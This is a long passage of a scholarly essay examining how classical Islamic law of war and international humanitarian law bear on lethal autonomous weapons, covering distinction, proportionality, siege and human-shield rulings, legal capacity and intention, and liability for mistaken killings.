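# The Islamic law of war and lethal autonomous weapons

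## The classical rules, the weapons and the link with the Geneva Conventions

Siyar is the branch of Islamic law that governs war, treaties and relations with non-Muslim powers. Muslim jurists have written its rules since the eighth century. Since about 2023, a handful of scholars, mostly in Iran, Pakistan and Indonesia, have asked what those rules imply for lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. They base part of their reasoning on international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaty and customary law on conduct in armed conflict, whose core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later Protocols.

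### Siyar and its sources

The first source of siyar is the Qur'an, followed by the hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. Jurists also draw on the orders that early Muslim leaders gave to their armies, and where none of these sources settles a question, they reason from them to a ruling. Ahmed Al-Dawoody, legal adviser on Islamic law at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes in the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium* that Islamic law remains mostly uncodified. A lawyer looking for a rule on warfare must therefore consult the books of the jurists.

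The most important of those books for war is *al-Siyar al-Kabir*, by the Iraqi jurist Muhammad al-Shaybani, who died in 805. It survives chiefly in the commentary of al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century jurist. Al-Shaybani describes a case, such as an archer whose bowstring snaps so that the arrow hits a man on his own side, and gives the ruling; al-Sarakhsi explains the reason for it. No classical jurist wrote about a machine that selects targets, so a modern jurist has to find an old case whose reasoning applies to the new weapon. Most of the disagreement in this field is about whether the reasoning in the old cases does apply.

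Al-Shaybani and al-Sarakhsi belonged to the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, along with the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Iran follows a Shia school, whose four sources of law include reason where the Sunni schools have analogy. The schools share most of their material but reach different results, for example on prisoners. After the battle of Badr in 624, the Prophet ordered his soldiers to treat their seventy captives well. As for what should finally happen to captives, the Qur'an (47:4) mentions release, freely or for ransom. According to Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser (2026), in *The protection of detainees in non-international armed conflict under international humanitarian law*, one group of classical jurists held that the ruler should free captives from a foreign enemy or exchange them for Muslim prisoners. Others let the ruler do whatever served the Muslims best, including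 executing or enslaving the captives.

Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's reasoning to a ruling on an unsettled question. Another qualified jurist may reach the opposite ruling, and neither opinion cancels the other. A state can turn an opinion into a statute, a court can apply it to the parties before it, and believers can choose to follow a scholar they trust (in Iran's school, lay believers are expected to follow one). Otherwise, a ruling on autonomous weapons is one jurist's view and binds no other jurist. Only a consensus of jurists would settle the question, and there is no consensus on these weapons.

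### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC, the Geneva organisation that assists victims of armed conflict and promotes IHL, defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, after activation, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The definition appears in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025 and updated in 2026. Once a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or sound, and it fires when the readings match a stored target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

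This definition does not require artificial intelligence, and even a landmine meets it. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves, missiles that lock on to a target someone has already picked, and software that recommends targets to an officer.

Weapons can also be sorted by the human's role, a classification that Human Rights Watch set out in a 2012 report and writers on Islamic law have adopted. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and strikes targets without anyone intervening. The ICRC's definition covers the last two, since even a supervised weapon fires without a person choosing the particular target.

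Such weapons are in service now. The ICRC lists mines, sensor-fused munitions, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears), the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, and the active protection systems that defend armoured vehicles. Armies have typically used them against projectiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Many are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and their effects on civilians led states to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armies bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets. The German research institute GIGA (2026) reports that autonomous weapons have been deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and judges that they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities.

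*Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility* (Muhammad and Rahmani, 2026) defines autonomous weapons more narrowly than the ICRC does. It reserves the term for AI systems that can analyse and respond to unforeseen situations, and it classes the running of a preset programme in a closed and familiar environment as automatism. Under this definition, a simple mine is not an autonomous weapon. The choice of definition affects which weapons a legal argument covers. An objection to machines that "decide" may not apply to a mine or a ship's gun, while a ruling against every autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense would outlaw equipment that armed forces have relied on for years.

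### The rules of international humanitarian law

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. Objects can also change status. A tank is a military object by its nature, but a civilian lorry is one only while it carries troops to the front.

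Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on the harm and advantage the attacker could foresee, so an unexpectedly bad outcome does not by itself show that the attack was unlawful.

Both rules require a judgement about a particular target at a particular time, but the user of an autonomous weapon cannot make it at the moment of the strike. The ICRC concludes that the user has to make this judgement at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out in the whole area and period of its operation. This may be feasible for a weapon that responds only to a type of military submarine, but the ICRC finds it hard to imagine for one that attacks people, since a soldier laying down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as a soldier about to shoulder one.

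Command responsibility holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Muhammad and Rahmani take its conditions from the Rwanda tribunal's *Bagilishema* judgment: the commander stood above the offenders in a chain of command, knew or should have known of their violations, and failed to punish them. They doubt that a machine can count as a subordinate, because its commander might not control what it does after launch and nobody can punish it. Their doubt seems fair, but it applies only to command responsibility. A commander who launches a weapon is also an attacker, and the ICRC holds that humans always make the decision to launch and remain accountable for its lawfulness.

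### Al-Dawoody's case for studying the two laws together

Before joining the ICRC, Al-Dawoody taught Islamic law at al-Azhar University in Cairo. His *Islamic law and international humanitarian law* surveys the war rules of the four Sunni schools. In *International humanitarian law and Islamic law*, Al-Dawoody (2024) argues for bringing those rules into humanitarian work, first because about two thirds of the ICRC's operations take place in Muslim countries in conflict. He also cites *The Roots of Restraint in War*, an ICRC study of what influences fighters, which found that law combined with the values beneath it changes behaviour more effectively than law alone.

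Religious law also gives soldiers a motive that treaties lack. Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser argue that for a Muslim soldier, obeying the rules of war is an act of worship. The soldier owes this duty to God, so it still applies when the enemy breaks the rules. Some armed groups that reject the Geneva Conventions are willing to discuss Islamic law, and in the two advisers' experience, many of these groups are proud that it is more than thirteen centuries older than the Conventions.

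It is harder to say how well this works in practice. Al-Dawoody's evidence comes largely from ICRC staff. Colleagues in Iraq and Somalia credit the dialogue with greater trust and a better understanding of IHL, but neither describes a case in which it changed how a force fought. The two-thirds figure shows how useful such influence would be if the ICRC had it.

He lists substantial parallels with IHL. Islamic law protects civilians in a similar way and requires humane treatment of prisoners. It prohibits mutilation, looting, perfidy, recruiting children, separating families, and deliberately damaging enemy property and the natural environment.

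Islamic law and IHL also differ in how they decide which rules apply. IHL considers who is fighting (states or organised armed groups) and how intensely, regardless of their motives. Classical jurists asked whether the enemy was outside or inside the caliphate, the single state under which Muslims then lived, at least in theory. Inside it, they distinguished apostates, violent fanatics and bandits from rebels proper, the bughah. Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser explain that to count as bughah, a group needed military organisation, actual use of force and a justification for fighting, such as a complaint of injustice. Motive therefore affected how captured rebels were treated, since government troops could not kill captured bughah and had to release them when hostilities ended. The caliphate no longer exists, and Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser call some of these rules obsolete, but certain armed groups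 still invoke them. The classical opinions that allowed a ruler to enslave prisoners, or to execute them without trial, directly conflict with IHL.

Islamic law also lacks the modern division between the law of war and human rights law. The ICRC's *Islamic law and the right to life in armed conflict* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive system with features of both. Rule-by-rule parallels therefore need some caution, since a rule that looks familiar may belong to a differently structured system.

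Muslim states took part in writing the modern rules. In *Anchoring protection*, Al-Dawoody and Damojipurapu (2025) examined the records of the 1974–1977 diplomatic conference that produced the first two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. In March 1974 Egypt's representative, Hamed Sultan, said that Islamic law already obliged armies to distinguish combatants from non-combatants and civilian property from military objectives. Syria cited the instructions of early Muslim leaders against killing children, the old and the sick, and its representative, Abdul-Latif Abdine, said that a comparison with Islamic practice would show little progress in 1,300 years. Saudi Arabia and Sudan pressed for the protection of places of worship, which the Holy See also supported, and the conference added them to its article on historical sites and works of art.

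That amendment is evidence of influence on the text, though not of Muslim influence alone. The speeches on distinction are weaker evidence, because they show that delegates recognised the rule as their own but not necessarily that they shaped it. Al-Dawoody and Damojipurapu themselves speak of only a partial glimpse.

In *Islamic Laws of War and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, the legal scholar Muhammadin complains that scholars of siyar have done little to explain how their subject should relate to international law, and that modern warfare raises issues classical scholarship never treated. Muhammadin also finds some jurists too apologetic, citing Nesrine Badawi's criticism that even Wahbah al-Zuhayli and Muhammad Abu Zahrah, two of the best-known modern authorities, compromised Islamic standards too hastily to prove that Islam conforms to international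 ones. At the other extreme, Ebrahim Afsah has suggested forgetting Islamic law altogether, which Muhammadin also considers a problem. If Badawi is right, the parallels between Islamic and international law may partly reflect which classical opinions modern writers preferred to keep.

Autonomous weapons are a fair test of whether jurists can do this work. Al-Dawoody appears to have published nothing on them. His links to the subject are his general writing and a colleague, Zia Ullah Rahmani, who is the ICRC's regional adviser for Islamic law in Pakistan and co-wrote *Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility*.

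### The treaty argument

The advisers Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser make an argument that could spare jurists much of the search for precedents. The Qur'an commands believers to keep their agreements (5:1, 16:91–94 and 17:34, among other verses). One of the verses they cite, 8:72, even places a treaty above the duty to help fellow Muslims who ask for aid against the treaty partner. Muslims may enter any treaty if they leave out provisions that blatantly contradict Islamic law, and Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser find no such provisions in IHL. All Muslim-majority states have ratified the Geneva Conventions, so Islamic law as well as international law requires them to obey the Conventions. Where a school's opinion departs from the treaty, the treaty prevails.

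Muhammad and Rahmani apply this to autonomous weapons. They argue that even if the sharia did not state the principles of distinction and proportionality, the duty to fulfil agreements would now make those principles part of it.

The proviso about contradiction matters a good deal. Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser presume that a state which signs a treaty has found it broadly compatible with Islamic law. That presumption may satisfy governments and those who accept their authority, but it will not persuade an armed group that recognises no law made by humans. Such groups have not joined the Conventions, although IHL is meant to bind them anyway. A few have made agreements of their own, for example against landmines, and the Qur'anic duty applies directly to those agreements.

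The argument also has a gap that its users tend to overlook. The detailed rules on distinction and proportionality in attack are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which fewer states have joined than the 1949 Conventions. Egypt joined in 1992, with a declaration that invoked the principles of the sharia. Pakistan and Iran have signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and Indonesia is not a party. Both rules still bind these three countries as customary law, but a custom is not obviously an agreement in the sense of the verses. The argument therefore needs another premise, perhaps that a state that joins the international legal order also consents to its customs.

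Even with that premise, the duty to keep agreements covers only existing IHL, and no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as a class. Muhammad and Rahmani interpret the existing rules as ruling out their use in attack. The ICRC considers some of these weapons already unlawful and others usable within strict limits, and it wants a new treaty to specify which are which. If the ICRC is right about the law, a Muslim state has a religious duty to observe those limits, but a complete prohibition under Islamic law would have to come from siyar itself.

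### The four main studies

Four studies make most of the case about autonomous weapons from Islamic sources. The earliest, from about 2023, is *The Proliferation of Autonomous Offensive Weapons in Islamic International Humanitarian Law*, by Khalife and Esma'iltabar, who work in the departments of international law and Islamic law at Tehran's University of Judicial Sciences and Administrative Services. They hold that the Qur'an, the traditions and reason all forbid the spread of such weapons, but concede that nobody can claim a consensus of jurists. Majid (2025) is the strictest. In *Manufacturing of fully autonomous weapons and their use in the war*, an article in Urdu, he argues from al-Shaybani and al-Sarakhsi that Muslims may neither make nor use these weapons. Ghulam Majid is a mufti and senior research officer at Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises the country's legislators.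 Muhammad and Rahmani, writing in the April–June 2026 issue of a Pakistani journal, find it unlawful to attack with these weapons but would allow their use to protect people and installations. Taj Muhammad is an assistant professor of law at Bahria University in Islamabad. Saputra and Daipon (2026), of the Islamic university UIN Sjech M. Djamil Djambek in Bukittinggi, Indonesia, published *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas* in June 2026. They accept that AI may assist military objectives, but deny that a machine can form the intention Islamic law requires for justified violence, so they place full responsibility on the humans who build, command and deploy it. They offer this as a framework for other jurists and expressly not as a fatwa.

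## Who may be attacked, and what harm to others is allowed

Majid, like Muhammad and Rahmani, takes the classical rule of distinction from Qur'an 2:190, in which God commands believers to fight those who fight them and not to transgress. Commentators took this ban to cover attacks on people who do not fight. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century commentator whom Majid quotes, says transgressions include mutilation; killing women, children, monks and old men who neither fight nor give counsel; and pointlessly burning trees or killing animals.

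### The protected classes

The Prophet's sayings protect five groups from attack: women, children, the old, monks and other clergy, and the *usafa*, hired workers who looked after an army's animals and baggage. In Al-Dawoody's account, the Prophet's companions and later jurists added the sick, the blind, the insane, farmers, traders and craftsmen. Al-Dawoody also extends the protection of hired workers, by analogy, to the medical staff and reporters who accompany a modern army.

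According to a passage in al-Shaybani's book that Majid quotes, Muslims should not kill women, children, the insane or the very old, because these people do not fight. The Prophet condemned the killing of women, saying "this one was not fighting", and sent word to his commander Khalid to spare children and hired workers. The passage adds that unbelief is among the gravest crimes, but that it is a matter between a person and God, who will punish it in the next world. In this world, Muslims fight to ward off the harm that fighters do. *The Rules of Killing at War* (Abou El Fadl, 1999) credits this reasoning to al-Sarakhsi, who wrote a commentary on al-Shaybani's book.

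Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century jurist known in Europe as Averroes, wrote that jurists disagreed about who may be killed because they disagreed about the legal cause for killing an enemy. Those who thought the cause was unbelief exempted no unbelievers, while those who thought it was the capacity to fight exempted peasants and serfs as well. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali who died in 1328, reports that some scholars considered unbelief sufficient cause for killing and spared women and children only because they could be useful to Muslims. He rejected that view, and Abou El Fadl finds that most jurists had done so since the tenth century. The argument against autonomous weapons depends on the majority position, because a jurist who counted every unbelieving man as a target would have little reason to care whether a machine could tell a farmer from a soldier.

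Protected people lose their protection if they fight. The commentator al-Razi defined fighters narrowly, as people actually taking part in the fighting, not those merely willing or prepared to. Other jurists discussed harder cases, which Al-Dawoody collects: a woman who throws stones at Muslim soldiers or guards a stronghold, a rich woman who pays for the enemy's army, a child who is king, and an old man who comes to the battlefield to help plan operations. Some jurists allowed soldiers to kill such people and others disapproved. A weapon's sensor might pick out the woman throwing stones, but it couldn't identify the woman who pays for the army by her appearance.

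### Sieges and human shields

These rules are harder to apply when the enemy retreats behind walls with its families than when soldiers fight with swords. The jurists therefore wrote a good deal about weapons that can also harm people who do not fight. In *Islamic Law and Weapons Jurisprudence Of Mass Destruction*, Al Salahin (2005) sorts their rulings under five headings: mangonels (engines that throw large stones) and the destruction of fortresses, burning the enemy, poison, the destruction of crops and cattle, and drowning.

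In another passage quoted by Majid, al-Shaybani sees no harm in burning an enemy's fortress, flooding it, setting up mangonels against it, cutting off its water, or fouling the water with blood, filth or poison. If protected people die as a result, the Muslims owe nothing for them. His main precedent is the siege of Ta'if in 630, where the Prophet's companion Salman al-Farisi proposed a mangonel and the Prophet had one set up, though Al-Dawoody leaves open whether anyone used it. Al-Sarakhsi justifies these methods as ways of obeying God's command to subdue the enemy and break its power.

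Other jurists set tighter limits. All of them allowed mangonels against a fortress when military necessity required it, but some prohibited fire outright and others permitted it only out of necessity or in retaliation. Abou El Fadl notes that they ruled out mangonels, fire and flooding against Muslim rebels unless absolutely necessary. They also disagreed about night attacks, because soldiers could not see whom they were hitting. In one report, the Prophet avoided such attacks. In another, when asked about night raids in which women and children might die, he did not forbid them. Fadel (2022), in *International law in general in the medieval Islamic world*, takes the second report to mean that the Prophet excused the incidental killing of women and children in legitimate operations.

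Tatarrus is the enemy's use of protected people as human shields, and the term also covers the rulings on attacking despite the shields. Jurists distinguished between shields who were the enemy's own women, children or old people and shields who were Muslims or non-Muslims living under Muslim rule. Al-Shaybani allows a Muslim to shoot even when the shields are Muslim children, and holds that an archer who hits a child owes nothing because he was aiming at the enemy. According to Al-Dawoody, the jurists broadly permitted shooting in both cases if it was necessary and the attackers aimed at the fighters and avoided the shields as far as they could. He adds, reasonably, that avoiding the shields seems impossible in practice.

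Jurists disagreed mainly about what counted as necessity. In the eleventh century, al-Mawardi and al-Shirazi thought the risk of a Muslim defeat was enough. In the thirteenth, al-Qurtubi saw necessity only if the whole Muslim nation would otherwise fall into enemy hands. A minority prohibited shooting at Muslim human shields altogether. They cited Qur'an 48:25, in which God says that He would have punished the unbelievers of Mecca if the believers living there had been separate from them.

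### Necessity, intention and proportionality

Majid draws two conditions from the siege and shield rulings. The attackers must have no other way to defeat the enemy, and they must intend to kill only the fighters. The passages he quotes clearly support the second condition. Al-Sarakhsi says that the besiegers' act is lawful because they meant it for the enemy, and al-Jassas, a tenth-century Hanafi, says much the same of shooting at a fortress that holds Muslim prisoners and children. None of the quoted rulings requires that the attackers have no other way to win. Majid takes that condition from the general maxim that necessity makes forbidden things permissible. However, Al-Dawoody's survey suggests that most jurists did require necessity of some kind.

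Majid's two conditions differ from proportionality under IHL because they set no limit on how many people may die. Suppose that thirty fighters hold a fortress where a thousand villagers have taken refuge, and that the besiegers can take it only by flooding it. If the besiegers want to kill only the fighters and regret the other deaths, they meet both conditions. Under IHL the attack would almost certainly be unlawful, because a thousand civilian deaths are excessive for the capture of one small garrison. In another respect the conditions are stricter than IHL, which allows an army to carry out an attack it doesn't need in order to win, as long as it takes feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

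The nearest classical parallel to the IHL rule of proportionality is in the debate on human shields. Some jurists allowed an attack that would kill the shields because many more Muslims would die in a defeat. They were weighing the shields' lives against Muslim lives, whereas IHL weighs harm to civilians on any side against a concrete military advantage.

Modern writers often make the parallel look closer. Al-Dawoody writes in a May 2025 ICRC factsheet that Islamic rulings prohibit incidental harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. That nearly repeats the wording of Additional Protocol I, and the factsheet names no classical jurist who put the rule that way. The factsheet then says that military necessity may permit indiscriminate weapons, but that under IHL necessity cannot justify departing from the rules. An army is not observing proportionality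 in the IHL sense if it may use an indiscriminate weapon whenever it needs to.

Islamic and modern international law appear to agree much more when their general aims are compared. *Exploring foundational convergence between the Islamic law of armed conflict* (2021), a study of al-Shaybani's book, compares the principles beneath the two laws rather than their specific rules, on the ground that the rules might mislead. This is a sensible way to show that al-Shaybani and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions had similar concerns, but it cannot show that they shared a rule, which is what matters here. Classical jurists limited incidental harm by asking whether an attack was necessary and whom the attackers were aiming at. The test of excessive harm seems to be a modern reconstruction from this classical material. A Muslim state may still have a religious duty to apply the test, if the treaty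 argument extends that far.

Al-Dawoody warns that some people now cite the old rulings on siege weapons to justify attacks on civilians, and even the use of chemical weapons. He thinks the rulings need review because they date from wars in which nobody could separate military from civilian property once the enemy had shut itself in.

### The argument from distinction

Majid's case against autonomous weapons begins from the protected classes. With support from Muhammad and Rahmani, it runs as follows:

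1. An army may not use a weapon that erases the line between fighters and non-fighters.
2. Autonomous weapons erase that line.
3. So an army may not use autonomous weapons.

Majid states premise 1 in general terms, but his own precedent contradicts it. Al-Shaybani allowed the mangonel, although it could not discriminate and its stones fell on soldiers and children alike. Majid replies that the permission covered only special situations, and that a mangonel's crew could intend to hit only the fighters, which a robot cannot. With this reply he in effect gives up premise 1 as a separate reason, and his argument depends on whether the machine itself, or only its operator, must hold the intention.

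He could repair the premise by following Al-Dawoody. If jurists allowed the mangonel because besiegers had no means of separating fighters from families, then an army that has such means is not permitted to use a cruder weapon. This version fits the old cases and seems right, but it is no longer an objection to autonomous weapons as such, because in some attacks they might be better than other weapons at distinguishing fighters from civilians.

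Premise 2 is a claim about what machines can do, so it needs evidence, and Majid offers little. He asks how a robot could recognise a Muslim in the enemy's ranks, or know that the enemy had forced him to come. But human archers could not always tell either, and al-Sarakhsi has a ruling for the archer who gets it wrong. Muhammad and Rahmani argue in more detail that fighters today often wear civilian clothes and mix with civilians, so only their conduct identifies them, and that a machine cannot read conduct, intent and context as a person can. They also argue that a machine cannot judge proportionality, because a small change in the situation may alter the balance between harm and advantage.

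They cite no source for the claim about reading conduct. For proportionality, and for the inability to recognise a wounded soldier, they rely on *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. They acknowledge that the report is fourteen years old and that the technology has advanced considerably since, but do not ask whether its findings still hold. Their literature review mentions two lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, who concluded in 2013 that compliance would depend on how sophisticated the technology was. If so, a report from 2012 is weak evidence about weapons in 2026.

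More recent work supports part of the premise. GIGA's verdict that these weapons are unreliable in cities is exactly what Muhammad and Rahmani need, but only for cities, and the ICRC's doubts are strongest about weapons that attack people. Neither applies to a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles. Where no civilians are present, there is no line between fighter and civilian for the weapon to erase, and Qur'an 2:190 gives no reason to object. (Soldiers who have surrendered or been wounded may still be there, and the law protects them too.)

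In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) takes this point much further, arguing that critics have misunderstood the rule. Distinction applies to attacks, and only the people who carry them out can comply with it or break it. A rifle cannot tell combatants from civilians, and the law does not require it to. Protocol I prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but Wood holds that commanders can direct autonomous weapons at such objectives. He adds that many of these weapons only have to recognise an object such as a tank or a radar. Whether an anti-tank weapon that might mistake a bulldozer for a tank is lawful depends on the battlefield.

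Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with up to ten civilians inside, including cleaners and secretaries. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and, by Wood's stipulation, three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. Using the bomb would in fact be illegal unless the drone were needed elsewhere, since Protocol I requires attackers to choose the means that will do least harm to civilians.

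An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near soldiers, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and picks out nobody in the legal sense. On this view, the commander is the attacker, and the target is the command centre in either case. This seems right about responsibility but is less convincing about distinction, because the commander knows that the weapon will single out some civilians and fire at them as though they were soldiers, which is close to what the rule was written to prevent.

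The classical cases support Wood here more than one might expect. The crew of a mangonel also aimed at a fortress knowing that some of the people inside were protected, and the jurists allowed it. The jurists who discussed human shields told attackers to spare the shields as far as possible, and the drone spares more people than the bomb. A jurist who followed these rulings and allowed the bomb would find it hard to forbid the drone without holding that the machine itself must have the right intention.

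Wood's evidence about what machines can do is not much more recent than Muhammad and Rahmani's. Wood cites publications from 2015 to 2020, including a BBC article about South Korean sentry guns, for the claims that machines can already match a uniform and recognise raised hands. The drone's error rate is invented for the example. Wood also grants that when nobody is shooting, a machine cannot tell an irregular fighter from a civilian. Soldiers usually cannot either, and both should hold fire until someone joins the fighting. Even then, a machine may miss a lookout or a person who directs mortar fire by mobile phone.

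Premise 2 is therefore true of some weapons in some places. The argument gives good grounds for prohibiting weapons that hunt people in towns or where fighters don't wear uniforms, which are the uses that worry most critics, but it does not support Majid's general prohibition.

### A fighter who falls

Muhammad and Rahmani give one example that does not depend on civilians being present. A fighter drops to the ground during an assault. He may be badly wounded, or he may be pretending so that he can shoot when the attackers come close. Muhammad and Rahmani hold that a human can assess this at once, but that data about his movements cannot settle it. This would be a problem if the weapon above him were an armed drone that selects its own targets and had already identified him as an enemy soldier.

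Article 41 of Protocol I forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as out of action. A wounded fighter qualifies only if his wound leaves him unable to defend himself and he refrains from any hostile act. If he is feigning incapacity and reaches for his rifle, he is a lawful target. Killing by such a trick is perfidy, which Islamic law also forbids.

Wood stresses that the duty varies with what the attacker can know. The law does not hold a pilot flying past at speed to the standard of an infantryman in the same trench, who can see the man's hands and hear him scream. This seems to allow a drone with poor sensors to fire where a soldier on the spot may not, which would give armed forces a reason to buy poor sensors. Wood partly avoids this result. Commanders must take a weapon's limits into account when they choose it, and Wood accepts that an autonomous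 weapon arguably needs either some means of recognising people who are out of action or a mission in which it cannot fire on those it has already wounded. A munition that explodes once, over soldiers who are still fighting, meets that requirement, but a drone that circles back and fires again at anyone in enemy uniform probably does not.

A jurist working from siyar has more trouble finding a rule against killing the wounded. The best-known ban comes from how Ali, the fourth caliph, treated the Muslims who rebelled against him, and Abou El Fadl explains that it belongs to the law on rebels. Even there, many jurists, particularly Hanafis, lifted the ban if the rebels had reinforcements. To apply that rule, the drone's operator would need to know whether the wounded man's side had reinforcements, as well as how badly he was hurt.

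If a wounded soldier is a foreign enemy, the jurist has to reason from the protected classes. Al-Shaybani's principle suggests sparing him, because he is unable to fight and so is not fighting, and later jurists did protect the sick and the incapacitated. But the jurists who let a ruler execute prisoners apparently did so because the prisoners might fight again, and a soldier whose wound will heal might too.

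The rules are clearer if an enemy gives a sign. One who asks for quarter (*aman*) must receive it, and Al-Dawoody says that a gesture is enough. His sincerity does not seem to matter much. Fadel notes that the Prophet accepted battlefield conversions even when the convert apparently only wanted to escape death, and that Qur'an 4:94 forbids Muslims who want plunder to attack someone who offers peace on the pretext that he is not a believer. IHL likewise protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and does not require his enemies to know what he is really thinking. On this point Muhammad and Rahmani ask more of the machine than either law does, since a weapon that reliably recognised raised hands would be recognising what the law requires.

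Their objection still holds for a man lying still, because he has given no sign. The First Geneva Convention protects wounded soldiers of any faith. For a state that regards keeping its treaties as a religious duty, the drone's user must therefore spare the man if he is truly out of action, but the convention does not specify how certain the user has to be.

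## Intention, legal capacity and who answers for a wrongful death

Whether the siege rulings cover autonomous weapons depends on whether the weapon or the person using it must intend to hit only the fighters. A wrongful death raises a similar question about who must compensate the victim's family and atone. Muslim jurists answer both questions with three concepts they developed for human beings.

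### Capacity, obligation and intention

*Ahliyya*, or legal capacity, comes in two kinds. The capacity to hold rights and bear duties (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) belongs even to a newborn, who can inherit property. The capacity to act with legal effect (*ahliyyat al-ada'*) requires reason, free will and moral awareness, so people gain it in full only when they grow up. *Taklif* is the burden of religious law. A person who bears it, a *mukallaf*, is sane and of age, can sin, and will answer to God. *Niyya* is the intention behind an act. The Prophet said that "deeds are judged by intentions", and jurists use intention to tell murder from accidental killing, and worship from the same movements made for another reason.

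Writers who discuss these concepts agree that a machine has no intention and cannot be a mukallaf. Saputra and Daipon explain that a targeting system calculates without deliberating about right and wrong, and that it cannot repent if it kills the wrong person. Muhammad and Rahmani list reason, maturity and being a Muslim among the conditions of taklif, and a machine cannot embrace Islam.

Jurists who write about AI in general mostly take the same view. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers that scholars from 20 countries presented to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Doha in May 2025. (Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence.) Eight of the papers dealt mainly with capacity, and all eight denied that AI is a mukallaf. One of them nevertheless suggested that AI might have a limited capacity for rights and duties,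 or even some capacity to act in certain contexts. Another paper discussed giving AI a legal personality like a company's. But a company can bear duties because the people behind it act for it, and even the papers more open to these ideas kept humans responsible for what AI does.

### Three arguments for prohibition

Muhammad and Rahmani's argument from capacity runs roughly as follows:

1. A military attack is lawful only if its actor is known and accountable.
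2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the weapon cannot be that actor, because it has no capacity.
3. No human being can be that actor either.
4. So it is unlawful to attack with autonomous weapons.

Nobody in this debate disputes premise 2. Muhammad and Rahmani cite no jurist for premise 1, but it is plausible, since retaliation, compensation and sin all presuppose someone who did the killing. Premise 3 is the weak one. Muhammad and Rahmani say a "responsibility gap" arises once the weapon lacks capacity, but this follows only if the weapon comes between the death and the people who built and launched it. Otherwise those people are the known and accountable actors whom premise 1 requires.

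They also argue from worship. Jihad, in the sense of justified war, is an act of worship, which is valid only if a mukallaf performs it with the intention of drawing near to God. A machine cannot do that, so its fighting is not jihad, and Muhammad and Rahmani infer that Islamic law cannot accept the force it uses. (If this worked, it would seem to rule out the defensive use that they permit as well.)

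Muhammad and Rahmani are surely right that a machine cannot perform jihad, but a soldier's fighting can be an act of worship even though his sword cannot worship. They themselves quote a hadith in which God admits three people to Paradise for a single arrow: the one who makes it, the one who supplies it and the one who shoots it. The people who make, supply and use a drone might earn merit in the same way.

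Saputra and Daipon also deny that a machine can perform jihad, but they point out that Islam never prohibited tools of war such as cannons or aircraft. They add that a soldier who fights out of personal revenge does not earn a martyr's reward, even if his actions serve a just cause. A missing intention can therefore make an act worthless as worship without making it unlawful. Muhammad and Rahmani's argument depends on the act being unlawful, but they don't explain why it would be. Saputra and Daipon worry instead that people who leave the killing to machines may stop feeling its moral weight, a concern that seems more reasonable.

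Majid argues from intention: a robot cannot mean to kill only the fighters, so the siege permissions do not extend to it.

The stones of a mangonel had no intentions either, and the jurists looked to the intentions of its crew. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon can likewise intend to kill only fighters. Majid could object that the crew aimed each stone, whereas this person aims at whoever later matches a profile. But al-Shaybani allowed flooding a fortress, where a general intention was enough because nobody picks out the people who drown. The intention must still be sincere. A commander who knows that his weapon cannot tell farmers from fighters can hardly claim to have aimed only at fighters when he sends it over a village.

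### The snapped bowstring and other mistakes

Majid also argues from what a Muslim soldier owes when he kills someone he should not have killed. He takes three cases from al-Shaybani's book and al-Sarakhsi's commentary.

In one case, an archer's bowstring snaps and the arrow flies back and hits a Muslim in his own ranks, or the arrow swerves and hits Muslims who have gone ahead to fight. The archer's aqila, the kin or associates who share his liability, must pay diya, the compensation for a killing. The archer himself must perform kaffara, an act of expiation. Under Qur'an 4:92, he must free a believing slave or, if he cannot, fast for two consecutive months.

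In another case, a soldier takes a man in the enemy's ranks for an enemy and kills him, but the man is a Muslim. Al-Sarakhsi says this is really a deliberate killing, because the soldier aimed at a particular person and hit him, and his false belief is not part of the act. The law nevertheless treats it as a mistake. Al-Sarakhsi bases this on the Prophet's practice, which Majid identifies as the case of al-Yaman, a Muslim whom other Muslims killed in the same error. The Prophet required them to pay diya.

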